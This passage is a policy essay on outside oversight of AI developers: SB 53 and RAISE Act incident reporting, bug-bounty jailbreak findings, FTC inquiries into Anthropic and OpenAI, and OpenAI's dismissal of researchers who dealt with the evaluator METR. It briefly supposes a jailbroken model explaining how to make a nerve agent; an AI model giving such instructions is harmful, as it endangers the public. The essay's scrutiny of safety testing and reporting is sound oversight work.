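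California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can report such incidents to the same office without getting the developer's permission or using its reporting form. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

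Most bounty findings would not count as incidents under any of these laws, which mainly cover harm that has already happened. If a tester shows that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and nobody has made one, the developer usually does not have to report it. Legislators had reason to set this limit, because a regulator that received every jailbreak would soon have the same backlog as the maintainers of curl. They could require developers to report only those jailbreaks that are universal and remain unfixed after a set time.

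SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. This could matter more for public contests than the rules on incidents. A company that advertised clean bounty results while it knew of a universal jailbreak might have to defend that statement in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Developers would probably worry more about the court case and the publicity.

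The FTC, which investigated Uber, can act on misleading claims under a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

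The FTC can compel a developer to hand over the reports it rejected, which no bounty hunter can do. But the FTC investigates in private, and the public may never see what it collects. The Uber case showed that the agency also needs outsiders who are free to contradict what a company tells it.

### When employees talk to outside evaluators

Employees can also contradict a company, and they often know things no outside test would reveal. An evaluator may not know, for example, that the developer tightened its filters for the test or that an earlier version failed. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

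OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

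Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and employees who work with evaluators aren't entitled to share all of them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees, because those who don't know exactly what the three did wrong will tend to tell evaluators less than the rules permit.

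The law gives such employees limited help. If safety staff find a serious danger, SB 53 protects them when they report it to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add evaluators that meet a published standard of independence and security, while still protecting trade secrets unrelated to safety.

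Developers could also settle this by contract. OpenAI has promised procedures for the outside assessors on its premises. These could list what employees may tell assessors without a manager's approval, such as whether the version being tested is the one customers will get. An employee who noticed a difference could then tell the assessors without risking dismissal.
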